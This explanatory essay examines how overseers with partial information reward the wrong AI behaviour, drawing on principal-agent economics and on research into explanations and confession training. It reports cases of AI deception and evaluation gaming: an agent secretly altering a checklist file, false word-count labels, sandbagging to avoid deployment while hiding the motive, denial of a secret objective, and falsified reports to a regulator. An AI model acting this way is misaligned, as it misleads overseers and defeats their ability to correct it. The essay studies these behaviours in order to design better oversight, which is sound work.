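In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges four programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings therefore contain no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities. The ratings are consistent even with her liking vulnerabilities, so the trainer might conclude that she wants more of them.

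Adding one program whose vulnerability she notices solves the problem. Suppose she gives 3 to the program whose flaw she missed, because she believes it is valid and has no other relevant features, and −7 to another valid program that she knows is vulnerable. A vulnerability she knows about must lower her rating by 10, so the trainer can correct the first program's rating from 3 to −7.

To make this correction, the trainer has to know that the first program is vulnerable and that the rater didn't notice. The trainer might learn the second fairly easily by asking raters what they think the agent did, as well as which output they prefer. But finding the flaws that raters miss is the original problem. A trainer who could reliably detect vulnerabilities could show the results to the rater, who would then give the right rating, and the trainer wouldn't need to model her beliefs.

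Lang and Forré agree that an exact belief model is unrealistic and propose a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can represent every pair of true returns and ratings that the other can. A model that covers the rater's true one and leaves no ambiguity gives the trainer the correct return function, even if nobody knows which features the rater uses.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use. This could work if weighted sums of the foundation model's internal features matched the features that people care about, both in what happened and in what the rater believes happened. They take some encouragement from sparse autoencoders, which use weighted sums to translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret.

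A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A foundation model may have very many internal features, so raters might have to judge a much wider variety of outputs before their feedback determined the value of each relevant feature. Lang and Forré describe the idea as a preliminary proposal and leave experiments to later work. For now, giving raters more of the record looks more practical than correcting for what they did not see.

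### Missing information and missing time in experiments

Lang and Forré also collect earlier experiments in which evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour because of what they believed had happened. In 2017, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for appearing to grasp a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 experiment, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a good goal (a diamond) or a bad one (a ghost), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another 2024 experiment, a language model made it look as though it had completed a checklist by changing a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge. Only the 2017 experiment involved human evaluators. To judge correctly, the evaluators needed another camera angle, the identity of the goal, or a record of changes to the file, rather than more time with the same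 observations.

In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators were short of time. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, accepting a wrong answer is an overestimation error of 1, so the rise in accepted wrong answers after RLHF looks much like deceptive inflation. The experiment does not directly test Lang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns raters who see only part of what happened and make the best use of what they see.

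Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when the training reward is always right. They rewarded one model only for correct answers to questions and another only for programs that passed every unit test. Both models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's reward did not depend on its explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

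The researchers take this as evidence that their models had learned from the ordinary, imperfect reward to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. Underestimation also matters because a developer who looked only at approval ratings would have seen little benefit from the more accurate training, and might have gone back to rewarding persuasive explanations.

A reviewer who sees only the test results for Sun and colleagues' altered software projects is in the same position as the user with the incomplete log. If she approves whatever passes, her ratings don't discourage the agent from making such changes.

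An experiment could separate the effects of missing information from those of too little time by having reviewers judge the same agent runs under four conditions. Some reviewers would see only the final result, and others would see the full record. Half of each group would have ten minutes, and the other half could take as long as they liked. If extra time helped only the reviewers who saw the full record, the other reviewers' mistakes would come from missing information. The researchers could then train a copy of the agent on the ratings from each condition and see which copies learned to hide their failures.

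## How clients and employers judge experts who know more than they do

Customers had to judge experts on partial information long before anyone trained an AI system on ratings. Suppose a woman takes a noisy car to a garage and pays for new brakes. The car stops well afterwards, but she never saw the old brakes and can't tell whether it would have stopped just as well with them.

When a car owner hires a mechanic, economists call her the principal and him the agent. She is the overseer, and she lacks two kinds of knowledge. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the standard terms. *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, means she cannot observe whether what the mechanic does serves her interests. For example, he may have cleaned the old brakes and charged her for new ones. *Hidden information*, or adverse selection, means she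 cannot fully assess his abilities before she hires him. Economists also use "hidden information" for what he knows about the job, such as how worn the brakes were when he took the wheel off.

According to Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that in problems of hidden action, extra information about the agent never hurts the principal and usually helps her. She can tie the agent's pay to what she learns, or ignore it.

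Brake repairs are a *credence good*, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) defines it as a good or service whose buyer cannot identify the quality that best fits her needs. Often she still can't after buying it, whereas a wine buyer finds out by drinking the wine. The mechanic can replace more than the car needs (overprovision), do too little to fix it (underprovision) or bill her for work he did not do (overcharging). Other economists use the term for goods whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food. The buyer's problem there is knowing how the food was produced, since an organic carrot may look and taste like any other.

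### Taxi rides in Athens

Taxi rides are a convenient credence good to study because a researcher can work out afterwards what the passenger should have received. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, sent undercover passengers on 348 rides along 16 routes in Athens. In each group of three, the passengers left the same stand for the same destination at almost the same time. The first passenger gave only the destination, in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested he didn't know the fare rules either, since these are the same throughout Greece.

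Each passenger carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could compare his route with the shortest of the three and calculate the correct fare. An ordinary passenger has only one ride to judge by and can't easily tell a needless detour from a way round a traffic jam.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took both Greek-speaking and English-speaking strangers on detours about twice as long as those of locals. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers. So passengers who seemed not to know the city got longer routes, and those who also seemed not to know the tariff were overcharged more often. Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that some drivers may simply have been more willing to cheat foreigners.

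In a 2011 version of the study, which covers 174 rides, Balafoutas and colleagues found overcharging on 19 rides, mostly through invented surcharges or the night tariff during the day. Detours were much more common, with 45% of rides at least 5% longer than the shortest route. The researchers point out that a driver accused of a detour can say he was avoiding traffic, but he has no such excuse for charging the wrong tariff. The detours did not save the strangers any time.

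Most drivers billed honestly, even with foreigners they would probably never see again. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) found a similar mixture in New York, where a consistent subset of drivers accounted for the average level of cheating on trips from LaGuardia airport to Manhattan. Those drivers also made the trip more often, so passengers met them more often than their share of all drivers would suggest.

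Training an AI system could remove that mixture of honest and dishonest drivers. If a developer rewarded an AI driver for the fares it collected from strangers, training would move it towards cheating, because that brings in more money.

### A tooth that needed no filling

*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) describes an experiment in which a patient visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray. The researchers chose a patient whose correct treatment they already knew, a man in his twenties with slight decay that had not gone through the enamel of his tooth. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who examined him independently before the visits agreed that he needed no treatment.

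Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Each of them proposed between one and six, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. The average cost estimate was 535 Swiss francs. An ordinary patient who accepted would probably never have found out that he didn't need the work, because his tooth would have felt fine either way.

Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes, although the four reference dentists thought the case left little room for error. Money probably mattered too. For each extra day a patient waited for an appointment, the chance that the dentist recommended unnecessary treatment fell by more than a percentage point, which is consistent with dentists using such treatment to fill free time. But the researchers did not assign the waiting times, and dentists with few patients may also be worse at reading X-rays.

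On half of the visits, the patient said he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give advice and was waiting for a reply. This did not significantly change how often dentists recommended unnecessary treatment. But Gottschalk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Chinese hospitals where showing some knowledge did help. Test patients with flu-like complaints got antibiotics 64% of the time, but only 39% if they signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

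Gottschalk and colleagues think the kind of knowledge matters. The advice about antibiotics applies to anyone with flu, so a patient can learn it in advance. Whether a particular tooth needs a filling depends on that tooth, so the patient can't find out from general reading about dentistry. The manager who has not seen the supplier's records is in the same position, however much she knows about contracts.

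### Telling the boss what she already thinks

An expert who gives advice can also gain by guessing what the client believes. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen when an employer has only her own judgement to go on in rewarding an employee. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias.

Suppose a boss asks an engineer how many spare pumps a plant should keep. She has a rough estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the right number. She can still encourage him to work carefully by paying him more the closer his estimate comes to hers. If her estimate has an error variance of 16, a careful estimate has one of 4, and a careless estimate has one of 25, then the average squared gap between his number and hers is

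16 + 4 = 20 if he is careful, and 16 + 25 = 41 if he is careless.

This works if their errors are unrelated and he doesn't know her number. If he finds out that she thinks the answer is 20, he can report 20 and close the gap without doing any work. Suppose he would have arrived at 30 if he had studied the plant. She should then have weighted each estimate by its reliability and settled on 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28. Instead she hears 20, takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident in her original, worse estimate.

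An employer could pay a worker a fixed wage, which would remove his reason to lie but also his reason to work hard. Prendergast found that firms may sometimes do best by giving up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. A developer cannot do the same with reinforcement learning, which changes an agent only by rewarding some outputs more than others.

Hanson objects that, on this theory, bosses should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Hiding an opinion would also be harder with an AI agent. A rater can keep her view out of the prompt, but an agent trained on many ratings may have learned what raters usually think, which is one way the sycophancy described earlier can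 arise.

### What an adviser's reputation rewards

An adviser may flatter the client's expectations even if she pays him a flat fee, because he wants her to think he is able. Suppose she must choose between options X and Y, and X is right with probability 0.7. Half of all advisers always know the answer, and the other half toss a coin. If every adviser follows his own signal, an able one recommends X 70% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the adviser is able becomes

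P(able | X) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58,

P(able | Y) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.38.

A guesser therefore gains by saying X. An able adviser who knows that Y is right also gains by saying X, and this does more harm. If all the advisers say X, the client chooses correctly 70% of the time, which she could have done without paying anyone, compared with 75% when each adviser follows his own signal.

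The client might notice that guessers favour X and give advisers less credit for recommending it. If guessers then say X 70% of the time, as able advisers do, her belief that the adviser is able stays at 0.5 whatever he recommends. An able adviser no longer harms his reputation by recommending Y, but he gains nothing by being right.

The incentives improve if she also sees which option turns out to be right:

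| What the client sees | Belief after advice for X | Belief after advice for Y |
|---|---|---|
| The advice only | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| The advice, which proves right | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The advice, which proves wrong | 0 | 0 |

An able adviser now recommends Y whenever he knows it is right. A guesser still says X, because his expected standing is higher with X (0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47) than with Y (0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20). X is also the best advice he can give. The client is then right 85% of the time. If she works out that guessers always say X, she will give less credit for a correct X and more for a correct Y, but a guesser still does slightly better with X.

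Advisers can lean towards the expected answer even when their reputation isn't at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who shares the client's preferences, except that he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting every project. He may recommend a project that looks good to her, since she is more likely to accept it, even when another would be better for both of them.

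### When seeing the decision makes it worse

The client in the last example always saw the advice, and seeing the outcome as well helped her. Prat (2005) starts with a client who always sees the outcome and asks whether she should also see what the expert did. His main case is an investor who knows a fund's return and could ask to see its portfolio. The fund manager does not know his own ability.

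Suppose half of all managers are able, and that technology shares beat those of large established companies (blue chips) in half of all years. Each manager does research that points to one or the other:

| How often research points to technology | When technology does better | When blue chips do better |
|---|---|---|
| Able manager | 90% | 10% |
| Weak manager | 30% | 20% |

If the investor sees only whether the manager picked the winner, she puts the probability that he is able at 0.62 after a success and 0.18 after a failure. He can do no better than follow his research, and managers pick the winner 72.5% of the time on average.

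Now suppose she also sees the portfolio. Research by able managers points to technology twice as often as research by weak managers, so buying technology makes a manager look able. Her belief that he is able is 0.75 if he buys technology and is right, but only 0.53 if he buys blue chips and is right. If he is wrong, it is 0.33 with technology and 0.125 with blue chips.

Consider a manager whose research points to blue chips. He is right with probability 0.68, so his expected standing is

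0.68 × 0.53 + 0.32 × 0.125 = 0.40 if he buys blue chips,

0.68 × 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.47 if he buys technology.

The manager buys technology even though his own evidence points against it. In this example, if the client sees the portfolio, no manager's choice can depend on his research, so managers pick the winner only half the time and the client learns nothing about which of them are able. She would do better to commit to never looking at the portfolio.

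This is consistent with Holmström because his principal can write a contract that ties pay to whatever she observes, while Prat's investor can only keep or replace the manager. Once the investor has seen the portfolio, she cannot help drawing conclusions from it. Prat also finds that the investor should be more willing to look at the manager's decision when she is more likely to see the outcome, because a manager who copies an able manager's choices will then often turn out to be wrong.

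Prat cites evidence that American mutual funds, whose investors saw the portfolio only twice a year, did better than pension funds, whose clients had fuller access. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways. An AI developer could base the reward only on the result and keep the full record for audits, which comes close to the commitment Prat recommends. If raters read the record before they score a run, they might reward the system for doing whatever they expect a capable agent to do.

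### Remedies and what each one needs

Customers can protect themselves by making the expert liable for inadequate work or by verifying what he delivered. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory experiment with 936 participants in which sellers knew whether each buyer needed a high-quality or low-quality service and buyers did not. In theory, either protection should have been enough to make the market work. The results were quite different:

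| Rule | Possible trades that took place | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45% | 18% |
| Sellers may charge only for what they provide | 50% | 16% |
| Sellers must provide at least what the buyer needs | 82% | 84% |

In theory, verification leads sellers to set prices that earn them the same profit from either service, so a selfish seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. But an envious or spiteful seller can still harm the buyer without losing any profit. In a follow-up with 128 people, fewer than a quarter behaved purely selfishly. Verification also requires evidence that the seller cannot fake. For example, a mechanic who shows a customer worn brakes may have taken them from another car.

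Liability worked much better in the experiment, where the rules prevented sellers from providing too little. In ordinary life, someone has to establish that the service failed. A court can't easily tell whether a treatment cured a headache, and a repaired car may break down a month later for an unrelated reason. Liability also does nothing to prevent unnecessary work. In the 2011 version of the Athens study, every taxi reached its destination, including those that took detours.

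A second opinion is useful only if the second expert can examine the same evidence and makes mistakes unrelated to the first expert's. If 28% of dentists would fill a sound tooth and a patient agrees only when two of them recommend it, his risk of an unnecessary filling falls to about 8%. If both dentists learned the same bad habit in dental school, the risk stays close to 28%. Requiring two recommendations also leaves more real cavities untreated. If each dentist independently spots a real cavity 90% of the time, both will spot it only 81% of the time. The client might learn more from experts who argue opposite sides, as in the AI debates discussed later.

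The client could also have one expert diagnose the problem and another treat it. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) point out in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* that experts have room for fraud because they do both. Separating the two works only if the expert who diagnoses has no share in the proceeds of treatment. In another study of Chinese hospitals that Gottschalk and colleagues cite, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors stood to receive kickbacks. The first expert must also be able to pass on the diagnosis, as with an X-ray, because the client pays for the examination twice if the second expert has to repeat it.

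Paying experts by outcome works only if the result appears in time, depends on the expert's choice, and looks different when the choice was wrong. A fund's return meets these conditions fairly well over many years, but dental work does not always meet them. If a patient paid his dentist for every tooth that was free of pain a year later, the dentist would earn the full fee for filling sound teeth. The network defender described earlier presents the same problem, because its owner cannot tell a month without attacks from a month of hidden attacks.

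Competition between experts protects buyers less reliably. When buyers in the laboratory market with no protection could choose among four sellers, trade rose from 45% to 73% and the average price of the high-quality service fell from 7.3 to 5.7. But underprovision rose from 53% to 73%, and total gains stayed roughly the same. Mimra and colleagues also found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

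### What principal-agent models imply about AI

Hanson uses this branch of economics to criticise one of Christiano's accounts of how AI could go badly. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue measurable targets that drift away from what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson reads this as a prediction about agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed for him to do the job. As he understands it, Christiano expects these rents to grow with the agents' intelligence until people are worse off than they were without AI. Hanson thinks the economic literature gives strong evidence against losses on that scale.

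Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. Suppose people have 100 units of wealth today, and AI systems help raise the total to 1,000 but keep 600. People are then four times richer, but they hold only 40% of the wealth and perhaps a similar share of influence over the future. Christiano thinks people would become poorer in absolute terms only if they came into conflict with the AI systems. Principal-agent models cannot settle this part of the dispute because they measure what an agent gains from the job, not what the agent later does with those gains.

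Hanson's argument is also weak where AI systems are far more capable than the people overseeing them, because principal-agent models rarely include such a gap. According to the economist Takuro Yamashita, when these models limit someone's ability to reason, they usually limit the agent's. Most of them also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. For example, a taxi passenger may not know whether his driver took a detour, but he knows that the driver could have taken one.

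The economist Daniel Garrett points out that economists could easily drop this assumption. Suppose an overseer rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. She expects it to capture the gas, and doesn't know that a certain chemical reaction would also remove it but kill everyone. Her reward then gives the system an incentive to use that reaction. Garrett suggests that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious. If so, the absence of catastrophes from their models is weak evidence that none will happen. But a model that assumes the overseer is unaware of a deadly option can't show how likely she is to be unaware of one, so the literature doesn't support the pessimists either.

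It is also hard to predict how large AI agents' rents would be. Complex work tends to raise rents because it is harder to monitor, but developers can copy AI systems cheaply and make them compete, which tends to lower rents. Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not be possible with a sufficiently powerful AI system.

Another difference, according to LaCroix, is that human experts have interests of their own, while an AI system has no inherent values and gets its objectives from its developers. Developers could avoid giving it a dentist's interest in selling fillings, although he thinks it is impossible to specify an objective completely and correctly. He adds that even a perfect objective would not eliminate unequal information. An agent that pursued only the company's interests could still misread the supplier's records without the manager noticing.

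## Asking the agent to explain itself

An overseer who lacks context could ask the agent for its reasons. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for an output y and an explanation z together, by

B(x, y, z) + λ Info(x, y, z).

Here B is the overseer's score for the output once she has the explanation, Info measures how much she learns from the explanation, and λ is the weight on Info. For the essay on a famous play, z could be a list of the works the agent drew on. The hope is that the agent will list its sources to raise Info and, since copying would then be obvious, write something original to raise B.

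### Why one combined reward fails

Suppose the agent can write an original essay that draws on few sources, or a derivative one that draws on many. It can hide the derivative essay's sources or list them. The table gives each option's total for three values of λ.

| Essay | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 0.6 | Total if λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, few sources | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
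| Derivative, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Derivative, many sources listed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

The original essay beats the one with hidden sources only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.9, so λ must be above 1. It beats the one with listed sources only if 0.8 + 0.1λ > 0.3 + λ, so λ must be below 0.56. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the agent always copies. It hides its sources when λ is below 0.6 and lists them when λ is above 0.6.

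To see why, suppose an agent writes nine derivative essays with hidden sources for every one with listed sources. Its average B is 0.84 and its average Info is 0.1, so it gives the overseer as much information as the original essay does and gets a higher score. This mixture beats the original for every λ, so at least one of the two kinds of essay in it does too.

The failure depends on the numbers. If the overseer gave the original essay 0.86 instead of 0.8, that essay would win for any λ between 0.4 and 0.62. But the developer would have to find that range without knowing which essays were original, and the range would probably change with the next assignment.

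According to William Saunders in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, when a good explanation would lower the score, the agent tends to choose either actions that it can explain well but that are not good, or actions that seem good while withholding the explanation. A derivative essay with 30 sources gives the agent more to disclose than an original one, so a high λ gives it an incentive to write derivative essays.

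### A separate explainer or a separate reward

A second model could write the explanation. The writer would be rewarded only with B and the explainer only with Info, so the explainer would lose nothing by exposing a copied essay. If the explainer always found the sources, a derivative essay would score 0.3, and the writer would do better with the original essay, which would score 0.8.

Like the weak test for flaws in the choice between P and Q, an unreliable explainer can still deter copying if the writer cannot predict its mistakes. Here, copying is worthwhile for the writer only if the explainer misses the sources more than five times in six. But training could teach the writer to favour sources that the explainer tends to miss. An explainer that sees only the finished essay also doesn't know what the writer read, just like the overseer.

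A recent proposal keeps the writer from adapting in this way. Earlier researchers had trained models to produce solutions that a weaker model could check, and found that the solutions became less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it and train a translator to put the solver's solutions into a checkable form while keeping the answers. The frozen solver can't learn to exploit the translator's weaknesses, but it also can't learn from what the translator exposes, so a solver that copies will keep copying.

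Christiano's idea is to keep a single model, which knows what it used, and train its essays and explanations with separate signals. The overseer's score trains the essays, and Info trains the explanations. If the model then explains every derivative essay fully, the overseer gives those essays 0.3 and the model learns to write original ones.

This assumes that training one output doesn't change the other, which is doubtful when the same network produces both. Essays whose sources the model fails to report still score 0.9, so training on the overseer's score favours kinds of copying that the model is bad at explaining. It also assumes that the overseer can measure Info, but a list of 12 sources looks complete to an overseer who doesn't know there is a thirteenth.

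### Learning from earlier explanations

Saunders suggested in 2017 that the overseer should use each explanation to judge later outputs instead of the current one. In his scheme, she scores each output before reading its explanation, but draws on all the explanations she has already read. Info rewards only what she could not have worked out from her own knowledge and those earlier explanations.

Suppose the agent submits a derivative essay and explains how it disguised its sources. It gets the full 0.9 for the essay and another λ for the explanation, so it has no incentive to hide anything. If it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and gives the essay 0.3 and the explanation, which she has already heard, almost nothing, so the original essay now scores higher.

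Each essay has to be a separate episode, so that the agent gains nothing in one essay by protecting its reward in another. An agent that cared about its total over many essays would keep a good trick secret and earn 0.9 each time. The agent's explanations must also generalise. If it says only that it copied a critic's article from 1974, the overseer learns about one source out of ten million. Learning how the agent finds and rewords its sources would be much more useful, because she could then look for signs of that process in a record of the agent's computation.

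Saunders lists several problems himself. The agent is harder to train, since each kind of explanation gets a high reward only once. It may also be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it, and nobody could detect the misbehaviour in the meantime. The scheme doesn't address tricks that have no general explanation. It also rewards the agent for inventing new tricks, since a new trick with its explanation gets a reward of 0.9 + λ, while the original essay gets 0.8 + 0.1λ. That may be acceptable in training, where nobody relies on the essays, but it would be bad in a setting like a hospital, where people rely on the agent's output.

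### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders also proposes an approach that does not require explanations, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. It starts from a method that has some chance, however small, of detecting a forbidden action, and sets a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments should be larger when they are less certain.

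Suppose the overseer compares each essay with one book chosen at random from a library of ten million. If the agent copied from a single book in the library, she catches it with probability p = 1/10,000,000. She sets the penalty at 1/p, or ten million points. The expected score of the copied essay is then

(1 − p) × 0.9 − p × (1/p) ≈ 0.9 − 1 = −0.1,

so the agent should write the original essay and take 0.8. The same method works on paper for the oracle model described earlier, in which the overseer would have to guess one of 2¹⁶⁰ seeds. She guesses once and sets a penalty of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

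The agent has to understand this arrangement because it will hardly ever be penalized. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would submit ten million copied essays, on average, before its first penalty. It would need about 100 million copied essays to estimate the average reward for copying to within 0.3. The developer could show the agent invented cases of plagiarism with their penalties, but the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of copying in those cases.

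False accusations are also a problem. If the overseer wrongly sees plagiarism in one comparison out of a million, an original essay has an expected penalty of ten points, and the agent does best to write nothing. Saunders briefly discusses this problem when he extends the idea beyond plagiarism. The overseer could draw a random string of text and treat it as advice about how the agent is deceiving her. She could ignore most strings, which would be gibberish, but he notes that some might persuade her that every safe action is forbidden.

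An overseer who never makes a false accusation can still distort the agent's choices if the agent is unsure whether its work resembles something in the library. Suppose an essay on Shakespeare is worth 0.8 but has a 10% chance of accidentally matching five books closely enough to count as plagiarism. A match with five books is five times as likely to be detected as a match with one, so the expected penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the expected score is about 0.3. An essay on an obscure blog post is worth 0.5 and has only a 1% chance of matching one book, so its expected score is about 0.49 and the agent writes that one instead. The agent also has a reason to prefer kinds of work in which violations would be hard to detect.

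Saunders proposes dividing the penalty by each essay's true chance of detection, so that every violation carries the same expected penalty. He says it is unrealistic to assume that anyone knows this chance. Underestimating it would still deter copying that the agent knows about, but would remove only part of the excessive caution.

### Paying for a confession

Picking advice at random is wasteful when the agent may already be able to tell the overseer what to look for. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model for providing that information. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a "confession", OpenAI's term for a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones, and assesses whether the answer satisfied each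 one. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Neither this score nor anything the model admits changes the reward for its answer, so a model that cheats on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the sentences do not have those lengths. In its confession, it reports that it broke the word-count rule.

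OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Most of these failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

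Another experiment is more informative about incentives because the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. On the word-count task, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, so the judge became worse at spotting broken rules in the answers. But the confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the difference by comparing how likely honesty is to be rewarded in each case. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, it does better to cheat. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of tricking the judge, but an honest one can point to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts that evidence 90% of the time, the model does better to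 confess honestly. Leike hoped for the same advantage in the code example, where a rater could confirm a bug once someone had pointed it out.

### Where confessions fail

The argument is much weaker for violations that the judge would never have suspected. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge might have a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering if the model admits only minor faults, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding a confession to the tampering and marking it as inaccurate. The model would then get more reward by admitting only the minor faults.

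The reader suggested a bonus for confessing to something serious. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a bonus of about 0.05 would be enough in this example. If the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would have to be about 4. A bonus that large would also give the model an incentive to invent serious faults, so the judge would need to be good at rejecting false confessions. The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing time and were penalising omissions heavily. They said confessions need more study before being deployed.

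Their January 2026 follow-up used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to say that it had broken a specific instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which the model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below 50%. An overseer who read that confession could mistake sabotage for incompetence.

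It is unclear how much of the improvement is greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers checked its earlier errors, they found no deliberate omissions. The training may mainly have made the model more thorough, which is still useful to an overseer who lacks context. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies when asked.

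Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4.1. They gave it an objective in its instructions and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, which was far more expensive. When questioned afterwards, the ordinary model always denied having a secret objective.

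The researchers then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them it gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it truthfully said, when asked, whether its answer was right. None of the exchanges concerned secret objectives, yet training raised the model's F1 score for admitting to one, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. It falsely claimed to have a secret objective in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

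The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model had a text to report. An agent that has unknowingly reworded a critic's article has no such text. The model also denied more when the researchers began with an open question about its secret objective than when they began with a multiple-choice one. Barak and colleagues expect their own method to have a related limitation, because a model may answer the overseer's questions honestly and never mention a problem she didn't think to ask about.

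OpenAI's separate reward also depends on the model treating confessions differently from its other answers, so that any habit of deceiving users does not carry over to them. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to create this separation with a marked block of text in which they trained models only to be honest. This worked no better than general honesty training, which raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike those in the training data. Models trained to lie about a fact also lied about it inside the block.

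A model might also be honest only when it believes someone is grading its honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines models related to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and varies what they believe about the grader. A version from late in training broke an explicit promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the opposite. Its behavior depended similarly on this belief in a task where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. These experiments did not test confessions, but an overseer who relies on confessions after deployment needs the model to stay honest when nobody is grading them.

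### What a confession leaves unchanged

OpenAI's design resembles Christiano's idea of separate signals but separates them further. In his version, the overseer reads the explanation before scoring the essay, so a full list of sources lowers a derivative essay's score to 0.3. In OpenAI's, the confession does not affect the answer's score, so the agent writes the derivative essay for 0.9 and then earns a further reward for listing its sources. The overseer learns where the essay came from, but the agent has no reason to stop copying. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Li and colleagues likewise found that their method left GPT-4.1 just as likely to complete its secret objective.

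Lowering an answer's reward whenever the model confesses to a fault would join the two signals again and give the model a reason to write answers whose faults it cannot report. Using confessions to repair the grader would be safer. For instance, after a model admits to faking word counts, a developer could have a program count the words, so that later answers with false labels would score badly. This is close to Saunders's first proposal and has the same weakness. Confessing to a trick would stop it from earning rewards, so a model that cared about its future rewards would have a reason not to confess.

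### When a warning helps

The manager would rather hear about a problem before she acts on the agent's advice than read a confession afterwards. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses when such a warning is worth giving. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot can sense whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the operator on the floor can't see the bracket.

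If the bracket is sound, the retrieval is worth +430 on average. If it is about to give way, the retrieval is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so she expects

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49.

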